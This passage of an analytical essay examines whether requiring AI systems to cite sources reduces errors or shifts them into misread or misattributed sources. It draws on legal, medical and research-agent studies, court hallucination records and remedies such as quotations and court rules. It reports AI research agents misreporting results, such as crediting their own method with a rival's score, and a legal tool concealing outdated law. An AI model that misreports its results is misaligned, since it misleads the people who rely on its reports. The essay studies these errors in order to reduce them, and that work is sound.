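If the requirement works at all, *F* falls, but the effect on the rest of the sum is less obvious. Under the shift hypothesis, the result is *substitution*, in which *M* rises by as much as *F* falls and the total stays the same. In a *reduction*, the total falls and misinterpretation makes up a larger share of the remaining errors. In *relabelled invention*, the model keeps making things up but credits them to real sources, so *I* rises. Courts have seen this last kind of error. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a Seventh Circuit opinion,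 *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms*, that discusses a fake quotation attributed to a real case.

The table shows invented figures for 1,000 claims.

| Main error | Before the requirement | After: substitution | After: reduction | After: relabelled invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Invented content | 60 | 60 | 30 | 250 |
| Misinterpretation | 80 | 270 | 60 | 80 |
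| Other | 60 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 120 | 400 |
| Misinterpretation as a share of the total | 20% | 68% | 50% | 20% |

In the reduction column, misinterpretation falls by a quarter, from 80 claims to 60, but its share of the errors rises from 20% to 50% because total errors fall by 70%. An auditor who found that half of all errors were misinterpretations might conclude that requiring sources had made things worse, even though every kind of error had become rarer.

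An audit that only checks whether sources exist would show the same improvement, from 200 to 10, in all three cases. Relabelled invention could also occur with a lower total. The table keeps the total at 400 to show that such an audit can miss a complete failure.

### Naming a source and having one

"Requiring sources" can mean telling a model to cite something for every claim, or giving it documents and telling it to use them. A model can follow the instruction to cite without having any documents, and *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), which tested four models under five sets of instructions, describes the fabricated references that result. Some pair a real journal or conference with a title it never published. Others list surnames of researchers in the right field who never wrote a paper together, or give a title that nearly matches a real paper's. Each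 part looks correct on its own, so checking the format does not catch the errors.

Requiring citations also creates new kinds of error. Suppose an answer without citations contains 80 true claims and 20 false ones. The developer asks for citations, the claims stay the same, and 15 of the true ones get a source that doesn't support them. The number of faulty claims rises from 20 to 35, although the number of false claims hasn't changed. A fair comparison therefore has to count false claims separately from failed citations, or compare two systems that both have to cite.

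### Legal research tools and GPT-4

Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools that retrieve documents and to GPT-4, which had instructions to cite case law but no documents. Because all four systems had to cite, the comparison is about the effect of having documents. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad.

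All three tools hallucinated on fewer questions than GPT-4. In the table, incomplete answers are refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations. The last column shows the share of all other answers that were hallucinated, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
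| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same overall hallucination rate for different reasons. Lexis+ AI gave complete answers to about 82% of the questions and hallucinated in about a fifth of those answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave complete answers to fewer than 40% and hallucinated in almost half of them. Its overall rate is low mostly because it answers fewer questions, which is partly because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers.

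When incomplete answers are left out, the Westlaw and Practical Law tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, but the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Westlaw's tool gave about 150 complete answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its 44% hallucination rate runs from roughly 36% to 52%. Lexis+ AI provides stronger evidence of a reduction in hallucinations, because it answered most of the questions and still hallucinated significantly less often than the other two tools.

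Comparing Westlaw's tool with GPT-4 comes closest to a same-model comparison, because the tool appears to run on GPT-4. However, the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", while the commercial tools could decline to answer. This instruction may have caused GPT-4 to make errors it would otherwise have avoided. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more claims that can be wrong. Westlaw's tool could therefore look better if errors were counted per claim rather than per answer.

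Jeff Pfeifer, an executive at LexisNexis, disputed the results, saying the company's own analysis suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. He could be right about ordinary use, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not offer their rates as estimates for all legal queries. The choice of questions matters less for the comparison with GPT-4, which answered the same ones. But the rates can't be compared with the 58–82% that an earlier study found for general-purpose models, because that study asked different questions.

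The study can't show which errors replaced which, because the researchers checked citations only in answers that were otherwise correct. Their examples do suggest a change in the kind of error. The one from GPT-4 is a statute that doesn't exist, while four of the ten from Westlaw's tool state the opposite of what a court decided. In one, the tool called a federal policy on swearing in broadcasts "arbitrary and capricious", although the Supreme Court had found it was not. But the researchers picked these examples to illustrate problems, so the counts don't show how common each kind of error is.

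Westlaw's tool also shows that a safeguard for sources can hide an error without removing it. In numerous answers, the tool stated a rule from an overruled case but did not cite the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes the sentence first, then adds citations and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. One such sentence, about when a court may decide related legal issues, used wording from a Missouri decision that was listed below the answer and that the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled on that point. Counting only bad citations would make this safeguard look successful, even though the outdated claim stays in the answer and becomes harder to check.

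### Medical answers with and without a search

Kevin Wu, Eric Wu, Daniel Ho and James Zou built SourceCheckup, a program that asks a model medical questions, splits the answers into statements, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the sources in the answer support each statement. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives early results for five models, based on 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

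Four of the five models often gave web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with web search did not have this problem, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The models without search did worse, and only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported.

Strict substitution would have left the number of unsupported statements unchanged, so these results point toward a reduction. But the five models differ in more than search, and SourceCheckup doesn't measure whether a statement is true. It counts a correct statement as unsupported if the link is dead, so search could improve the score just by supplying better links, while the number of false medical claims stayed the same.

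Some errors that remained with search were clear misinterpretations. For example, GPT-4 wrote that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, but cited a source that had found no support for this. Another error is harder to classify. GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the source discussed only biphasic ones, which send it in both directions. GPT-4 may have misinterpreted a figure from the source, or it may have supplied the figure from memory, which would make the error invented content under a real source's name, as relabelled invention predicts.

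The type of question also made a large difference. Only 30% of GPT-4's answers with search had full support when the questions came from Reddit, and it did better on questions based on medical reference sites. A system's error rate could therefore change after a new sourcing requirement only because its users had started asking different kinds of questions.

### The same model with search on and off

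*Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of search, because the researchers tested ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search. They asked for references to papers on guidelines for 25 topics in ear, nose and throat medicine, and repeated the questions on three consecutive days. These chatbots and two older versions returned 1,947 references in total, which the researchers checked against research databases.

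The ChatGPT versions with search were more accurate than those without it, but only 51% of the references from the best one, ChatGPT-4.1 with search, were accurate. No version gave more than 22% entirely false references on any day, so at least 27% of the references from ChatGPT-4.1 with search must have been partly right, with something missing or wrong.

Many of these errors are wrong details in a reference to a real paper. A chatbot would name the right paper but add authors who seemed to come from other works on the same web page, or it would give a DOI (the paper's permanent identifier) with the wrong last digit. A wrong digit can lead to a different real paper, and a program that tests whether links work would then accept the reference.

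The results are good evidence that search makes references more accurate, at least for these two models. The researchers could not measure misinterpretation because they asked only for references, so the chatbots made no claims that a source could support.

### What is left when the sources are real

In studies of newer agents, fabrication has almost disappeared, but other errors remain. In *OpenBioRQ*, three agents gave 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and trial records. A judge model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as leading to the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so the full text may fully support some claims they marked as partly supported.

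These percentages can also be a poor guide to how many errors a reader meets. According to the first judge, 56.7% of GLM-5.1's real citations led to the wrong paper, compared with 13.1% of DeepSeek-V4's. But GLM-5.1 gave only 97 real citations and DeepSeek-V4 gave 3,342, so about 55 citations from GLM-5.1 and about 440 from DeepSeek-V4 led to the wrong paper. DeepSeek-V4 also gave far more citations that supported their claims, so comparing the models requires both the rate and the number of errors.

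Evidence for relabelled invention is harder to find because it requires a record of everything the system read. In CITETRACE, most unsupported claims were absent from the cited page, but they could have come from another page. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents, along with the agents' files. People found 53 unsupported numbers in two samples. Of these, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run, and the other six were not in the files. The samples were not representative, and correcting for this puts the share of misplaced numbers at 81%.

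In one paper, an agent credited its own method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was trying to beat. Another paper reported that a quantum computation needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the 1.57 came from a line recording a step's duration in seconds. A reader who saw only the papers might have thought the agents had made these numbers up.

Misplaced numbers may make up a smaller share of errors when agents research the web. A model has no memory of an experiment an agent has just run, so it has to get the result from the files. It does have memories of medicine, law and history, and can use them when a page doesn't contain the information it needs. Hirsch and colleagues' traces of research agents are consistent with a mixture of errors, since about three in ten errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations and nearly all the rest were citation mistakes.

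### Fabrication also changes from model to model

A developer who introduces a rule on sources often changes the model at about the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable. Liu and colleagues show that the model can have a large effect. They gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, that had each been the default for free users, and checked more than 8,000 citations to court cases.

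Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were to a case that didn't exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The increase from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

If a law firm had told its staff to demand real sources when it moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, fabricated citations would have fallen by about 95%, and the firm might have credited its new rule. A firm that introduced the rule while moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 could have seen fabrication increase fivefold and decided that the rule was useless.

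Newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. A model is presumably more likely to recall a famous case correctly, but fame can't fully explain the difference in fabrication, because the GPT-4o models cited more obscure cases and still fabricated far less than GPT-3.5.

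The low fabrication rates also limit how much substitution could explain, because each fabricated citation can become at most one misinterpreted citation. If 6.57% of a model's citations are fabricated, complete substitution adds at most 6.57 percentage points to its misinterpretation rate. Seo and colleagues found that 42% of GPT-5's citations did not support their claims when the model could search. The two studies used different questions, model versions and methods, so the difference between their figures is not meaningful. Still, for substitution to explain most of those failures, GPT-5 without search would have to fabricate citations several times as often on those questions as GPT-5.1 did in legal drafting.

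Many failures more likely come from claims that a model would otherwise have left uncited. When it has to cite something for each one, it gives some of them pages that don't support them. Other failures probably come from misreadings that also occurred before citations were required.

### Why court cases can't show the trend

Court decisions might offer a way to follow the errors over time. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material hallucinated by AI, and it classifies the errors in each case. Pfefferkorn explains on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that the types include fabricated cases, false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of real cases, and cases that are no longer good law.

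The list contained 719 cases in mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had grown to 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill. It gained 736 cases in the first five months and 729 in the next five. Charlotin told Scientific American in 2026 that the number of decisions had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. The list's growth is consistent with that if some of the additions were older decisions.

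The total can stay steady while the mix of error types changes. Social Science Space reports that fabricated citations were the most common type and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent, but it does not track the types over time. Some cases involve no fabricated source. On Charlotin's list, the November 2025 entry for *LaRoche v. Sterett* records only one false quotation, and the entry for *Matter of Matos* from the same month records only three misrepresented cases. But misrepresentation also occurred earlier. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

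The larger problem is that the list contains only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. An opposing lawyer can detect a fabricated case when a database search doesn't find it, but has to read a real case to detect that it was misrepresented. UNC Law Library calls misrepresentations "trickier" for courts and notes that we see only the people who got caught.

Suppose that filings contain 100 fabricated cases and 300 misrepresented ones, and that courts notice 80% of the fabrications and 10% of the misrepresentations. The list would show 80 fabrications and 30 misrepresentations. Fabrication would make up 73% of the recorded errors but only 25% of the real ones. (These figures are invented.)

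A change in detection could also look like a change in the errors. If courts began using software that flags nonexistent cases, recorded fabrications would rise even if lawyers submitted no more of them. Detecting one type of error can also lead to detecting another, because a judge who finds one invented case has a reason to read the rest of the citations. Some of the seven misrepresentations in *Mata* might never have been found if the other cases had been real.

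Even deciding that a source is fabricated depends on good records. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis copied the full text of the invented decision into their databases, with links from its citations, and removed it within days. Automatic counts can make the opposite error and treat real sources as fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 939 citations that its first version had classified as nonexistent and could not confirm that any was fabricated.

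### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers could separate the effect of citing from the effect of having documents by giving one model the same questions under four conditions.

| | No documents | A fixed set of documents |
|---|---|---|
| **No request for citations** | A | B |
| **A citation required for every claim** | C | D |

Comparing B with D shows the effect of requiring citations when the model has documents to cite. Comparing C with D shows the effect of providing documents when citations are required, which is roughly what the legal and medical studies tested. The documents must be identical in B and D, since a new search could find better or worse pages. The prompt must also allow the model to decline in all four conditions, so that an instruction not to hedge can't distort one of them.

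One group of graders would judge whether each claim is true, with the citations removed so that an impressive source can't influence them. Another group would compare the claims with their sources in conditions C and D and classify the errors. They would need a log of everything the model read. For each condition, the researchers would publish the number of false claims, failed citations of each class, correct claims and unanswered questions. Counting correct claims matters because a model can reduce its errors by saying less, as Ask Practical Law AI did.

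Under substitution, fabricated sources fall from C to D, misinterpretations rise by about the same number, and the total number of errors does not change. Under relabelled invention, claims found in none of the documents replace the fabricated sources. A reduction requires a lower total in D than in C. If the benefit goes beyond better links, false claims should also fall.

The test needs a fairly large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the share of faulty claims from *p₁* to *p₂*, each condition needs about

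n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent claims. For a fall from 20% to 15%, that is about 900. Errors cluster within answers, and with ten claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect of 2.8 raises the number to about 2,500 claims, or 250 answers.

Confirming substitution would take more data, because it predicts that the total share of faulty claims stays the same, and a small study can miss a real change. The researchers would have to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as none. If they chose three percentage points, the whole confidence interval would have to lie between −3 and +3. With 20% of claims faulty, this takes about 380 answers in each condition, even if the measured difference is exactly zero. Comparing the answers question by question would require fewer answers. The researchers should also repeat the experiment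 with several models, since the documents can correct little in a model that rarely invents sources.

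## How readers treat citations, and what helps them find a wrong one

A citation can raise a reader's trust in an answer even if the reader never looks at the source. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this with 303 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. In March 2024, each participant asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences.

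Each participant was assigned at random to see zero, one or five citations per answer. For some, the citations were the top Google results for the text of the answer. For others, they came from earlier participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer. Both kinds appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see its web address.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

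Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but the 0.13-point increase for random citations is weak evidence. The group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.1, so the true effect could be zero. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent. If those ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the standard errors would be about 1.9 times as large. The effect of relevant citations would still be significant, but the difference between relevant and random citations would not.

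That difference is also hard to explain as a reaction to the citations. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one without doing so. Chance differences between the two groups may explain much of the gap.

Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, though checking meant only looking at a web address, not opening the page. The researchers expected this because people feel less need to supervise someone they trust. But the data can't show whether distrust led people to check or the addresses made them distrustful. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

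The number of citations seems to matter more when people compare two answers side by side. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes between anonymous answers from models with web search, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. They also used a language model to judge whether each citation supported its claim in a sample of about 800 conversations. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same positive association with votes (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27), so there is no sign that voters penalized irrelevant citations. However, these are correlations, and longer answers, which may contain more citations of both kinds, also tended to win.

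### How often readers open a source

In everyday searches, people rarely open the sources that an AI answer cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above the search results, people clicked one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

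The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers collected only the first three sources in each Overview, and according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 88% of Overviews cited three or more. They collected the links by repeating the searches in April, so some Overviews may have changed by then. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews* describes a different study, in which 19% of mobile searchers and 7.4% of desktop searchers clicked a citation. Those figures seem to count people rather than visits, and one person can make many visits.

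Even people asked to judge accuracy often skip the sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

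Readers may also check less when the source is reputable. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a UK survey for a publishers' association, whose members want people to click. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer. About a third of users said they would not feel the need to click if they completely trusted the source. Readers could therefore miss a misreading of a respected newspaper more easily than one of an unknown blog.

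### Misread sources and fabricated ones

A misread source usually takes more time and skill to detect than a fabricated one, because somebody has to read the source. Suppose looking up a court case in a database takes one minute and reading the relevant part of the opinion takes 20. Checking that 30 cases exist then takes half an hour, and checking what they hold takes ten hours. A clerk or a program can look up the cases, but checking what they hold requires somebody who understands the law.

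Fixing the obvious part of an error can make the rest harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false legal claims. A text search can show that a quotation is false, but not that a paraphrase is.

A reader who opens a real article that an AI system has misread may find the right answer there, whereas searching for a fabricated article shows only that the citation is bad. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether readers do this. They gave 308 US adults difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with links to three real, relevant and generally accurate web pages.

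The links reduced agreement with Theta's wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when the answers had no explanation, and from 82.8% to 76.9% when they had one. The links also increased agreement with correct answers, so participants didn't simply become more suspicious.

This is good evidence that real sources can help, but when Theta was wrong, participants usually answered incorrectly even if they had clicked a source. They gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they did not. Careful people may be more likely both to click and to answer correctly, so the source may not account for the whole difference. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source.

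Whether a misread source does more harm than a fabricated one depends on who reads the answer. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer has a reason to read the cited cases and the training to understand them, so a real source is a safeguard because the lawyer can check the answer against it. A person who asks a chatbot about a medicine may be the only one who reads the answer, and may not open the source or understand it. For that person, a misread source can do more harm, because a program could have removed a fabricated one before the answer appeared.

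### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies make errors easier for readers to see, while others make somebody else responsible for finding them.

| Remedy | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotations with a page or passage | Invented content, altered wording | Quotations out of context, missing evidence | Measured: readers check faster |
| Software that links claims to source text | Claims absent from the source, changed details | Qualifiers outside the linked text | In use; one product did poorly in 2024 |
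| Labels for quotation, paraphrase and inference | Inferences beyond the source | Unsuitable sources, wrong labels | Proposed only |
| A second checker who does not see the first verdict | Misreadings that mislead one checker | Misreadings that mislead both | Tested with fingerprints; proposed for AI citations |
| Fewer, better-chosen sources | Unsuitable sources | Misreadings of good sources | Indirect evidence only |
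| Court rules on accurate citation | Errors that lawyers find when they check | Errors in sources that nobody reads | Adopted; effect unknown |
| Reviews of serious errors | Faults that cause repeated errors | Errors that nobody reports | Proposed only |

### Exact quotations

The best measurements concern quotations. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), 31 paid annotators checked answers to 480 questions. The researchers had GPT-4 present the same source quotations in different ways. Some answers repeated them word for word, some paraphrased them, some condensed them into a conclusion, and some added further claims.

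Annotators took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one. The sentences that took longest to check, about three times as long as quoted ones, came from a system that generated its answers without consulting sources and found citations afterwards. Part of the extra time may be due to the number of citations, which averaged 3.14 per cited sentence for that system and 1.19 for the quoted answers.

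Quotations are faster to check because a program can confirm the wording, so the reader only has to check the context. Readers can also search for the quoted words, which makes page numbers less necessary. But the study measured how quickly annotators reached a decision, not how many planted errors they found.

An exact quotation can still mislead. If a source says a city cut the working day "for bus drivers on night routes", an answer can quote just "for bus drivers". A reader who sees only the quotation won't notice the missing qualifier.

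Quotations also make answers less useful. When someone asked how often to test their blood sugar, the quoted answer was nine passages long and included instructions for pricking a finger. The condensed version began with the advice to test as often as their doctor recommends. A sensible compromise is to state the conclusion in plain language and put the supporting quotation, with the sentences around it, directly below.

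### Links to the source text

Software can show readers the relevant passage without filling the answer with quotations. The interview study *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) includes a design in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the cited page. Sarkar and colleagues describe several similar research tools, including Traceable Texts, which links phrases in a summary to the matching phrases in the source. Another, attribution gradients, splits an answer into claims and sorts the evidence for each into supporting and contradicting. Sorting the evidence this way could expose missing evidence as well as misreadings.

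Links to specific passages work only if the passages support the claims. Worledge and colleagues tested a Google Gemini feature that directed users to specific sentences in its sources. In August and September 2024, the cited sources fully supported only 15.0% of Gemini's sentences. Annotators took longer to check Gemini's output than the condensed answers, even though Gemini gave only one citation per cited sentence. The result is too old to describe Gemini now, but it shows that a link can point to a specific sentence that doesn't support the claim.

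Readers should be able to see the cited passage with as little effort as possible. In the study by Ouyang and Narechania, participants hovered over references more often than they clicked them, so more readers would probably see an excerpt that appears on hovering than would follow a link. The software should also show the text around the excerpt, because a model that missed a qualifier when it read the source may leave out the same qualifier when it chooses the excerpt.

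### Labels for quotation, paraphrase and inference

Labels that distinguish quotations from inferences could let a reader with only two minutes skip the quotations and check the inferences. Sarkar and colleagues proposed such labels but have not tested them with readers. They worry that a label saying only "supported" may discourage people from asking how a source supports a claim. More detailed labels could have the same effect if readers take "quotation" to mean "correct".

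To test this, researchers could give two groups the same answers with known errors and show the labels to only one group. They should count the errors each group finds and the correct claims it rejects. The test should include some wrong labels, because a model that mistakes its own inference for a paraphrase will also label it a paraphrase.

The legal database Lexis plans a different kind of label for court decisions that discuss false citations. According to UNC Law Library, a notice will explain what is false, for example a fictional holding attributed to a real case. The notice can stop lawyers from copying a known error, but only after a court has found it.

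### A second checker

Fingerprint studies suggest that an independent second examiner who does not know the first examiner's conclusion would catch most errors. For AI citations, this means giving the second checker only the claim and the source. Doing so could catch many wrong citations, but it could also raise many false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, and each checker catches 84% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones. One checker finds 84 errors and raises 90 false alarms. If two checkers make independent mistakes and a flag from either one counts, they find about 97 errors and raise 171 false alarms. A person then has to review 268 flags instead of 174.

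If the two checkers always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. This is a risk with language models because they often learn from much of the same text. A different model is probably better than a second copy of the first, but developers should still measure how often both miss the same citation. In the example, independent checkers would both miss about 2.6% of the unsupported citations. If the measured share is close to the 16% that one checker misses alone, the second checker is not worth adding, and a human reader may be a better choice.

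### Fewer and better sources

A developer can give readers less to check by citing only the sources that a claim needs. Extra citations may add little trust, since Ding and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between one citation and five. However, 58% of the participants with five citations checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 25% of those with one. Fewer citations therefore won't necessarily lead to more checking, although participants with five had more chances to check and may not have checked each citation more carefully.

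An AI system that chooses better sources will cite fewer unsuitable ones, but it can still misread them. In the study by Seo and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 relied most on official sources, but its citations often failed the test of whether they supported its claims. Developers may also have little commercial reason to choose better sources. In Miroyan and colleagues' data, users tended to prefer answers that cited more sources, and they favored answers citing social media and community blogs over those citing Wikipedia.

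A proper test of this remedy would keep the claims the same, vary the number and quality of the sources, and measure how many errors readers find.

### Court rules

Courts have begun to require that cited cases be cited accurately, as well as exist. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) amended its rule on signing court filings in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. Since June 15, anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers lawyers and people who represent themselves, whether or not they used AI, and possible sanctions include legal fees and dismissal of the case. It replaced local requirements to disclose the use of AI or certify accuracy.

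The rule does not define "accurately cited", which could mean only that the case name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the claim. Only the broader reading covers misinterpretation, although signers must separately represent that there are good grounds for the filing. A clearer rule would require the signer to have read the cited passage and to believe that it supports the claim.

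Other courts require people to check AI output. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut requires filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and violations can end a case. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI.

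These rules are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce errors. They give lawyers a reason to check, but their effect depends on how likely lawyers are to get caught. If courts mostly catch fabricated cases, a lawyer may do no more than run a program that confirms each case exists. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings automatically and provide free access to official opinions, so people without a subscription can check what a case says. Courts could also read a few randomly chosen citations in each brief, which would give lawyers a reason to get all of them right.

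### Reviewing serious errors

Morgan, whose study of exonerations supplied the forensic categories used earlier, proposes that forensic organizations treat wrongful convictions as "sentinel events", errors serious enough to reveal a fault in the system. The National Institute of Justice compares this to air traffic control, where a grave error leads to a review to prevent another. Morgan believes that better technology or standards might have prevented about half of the wrongful convictions he studied, but this is his judgment about past cases and doesn't measure the effect of such reviews.

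An AI developer could use the same approach when a misread source causes serious harm. Suppose an answer about a drug leaves out a warning for pregnant women. The developer would use the system's log to find where the warning disappeared. If an agent dropped it while summarizing the page, the developer would check other summaries for missing warnings, correct the fault and test the system on new pages. Fixing only that answer would leave the fault in place for other drugs.

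This proposal depends on detailed logs and on somebody noticing the first error. Readers seldom open sources, so they will miss many misreadings, and the ones they report will tend to be obvious. A developer therefore also needs to check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody has complained about.
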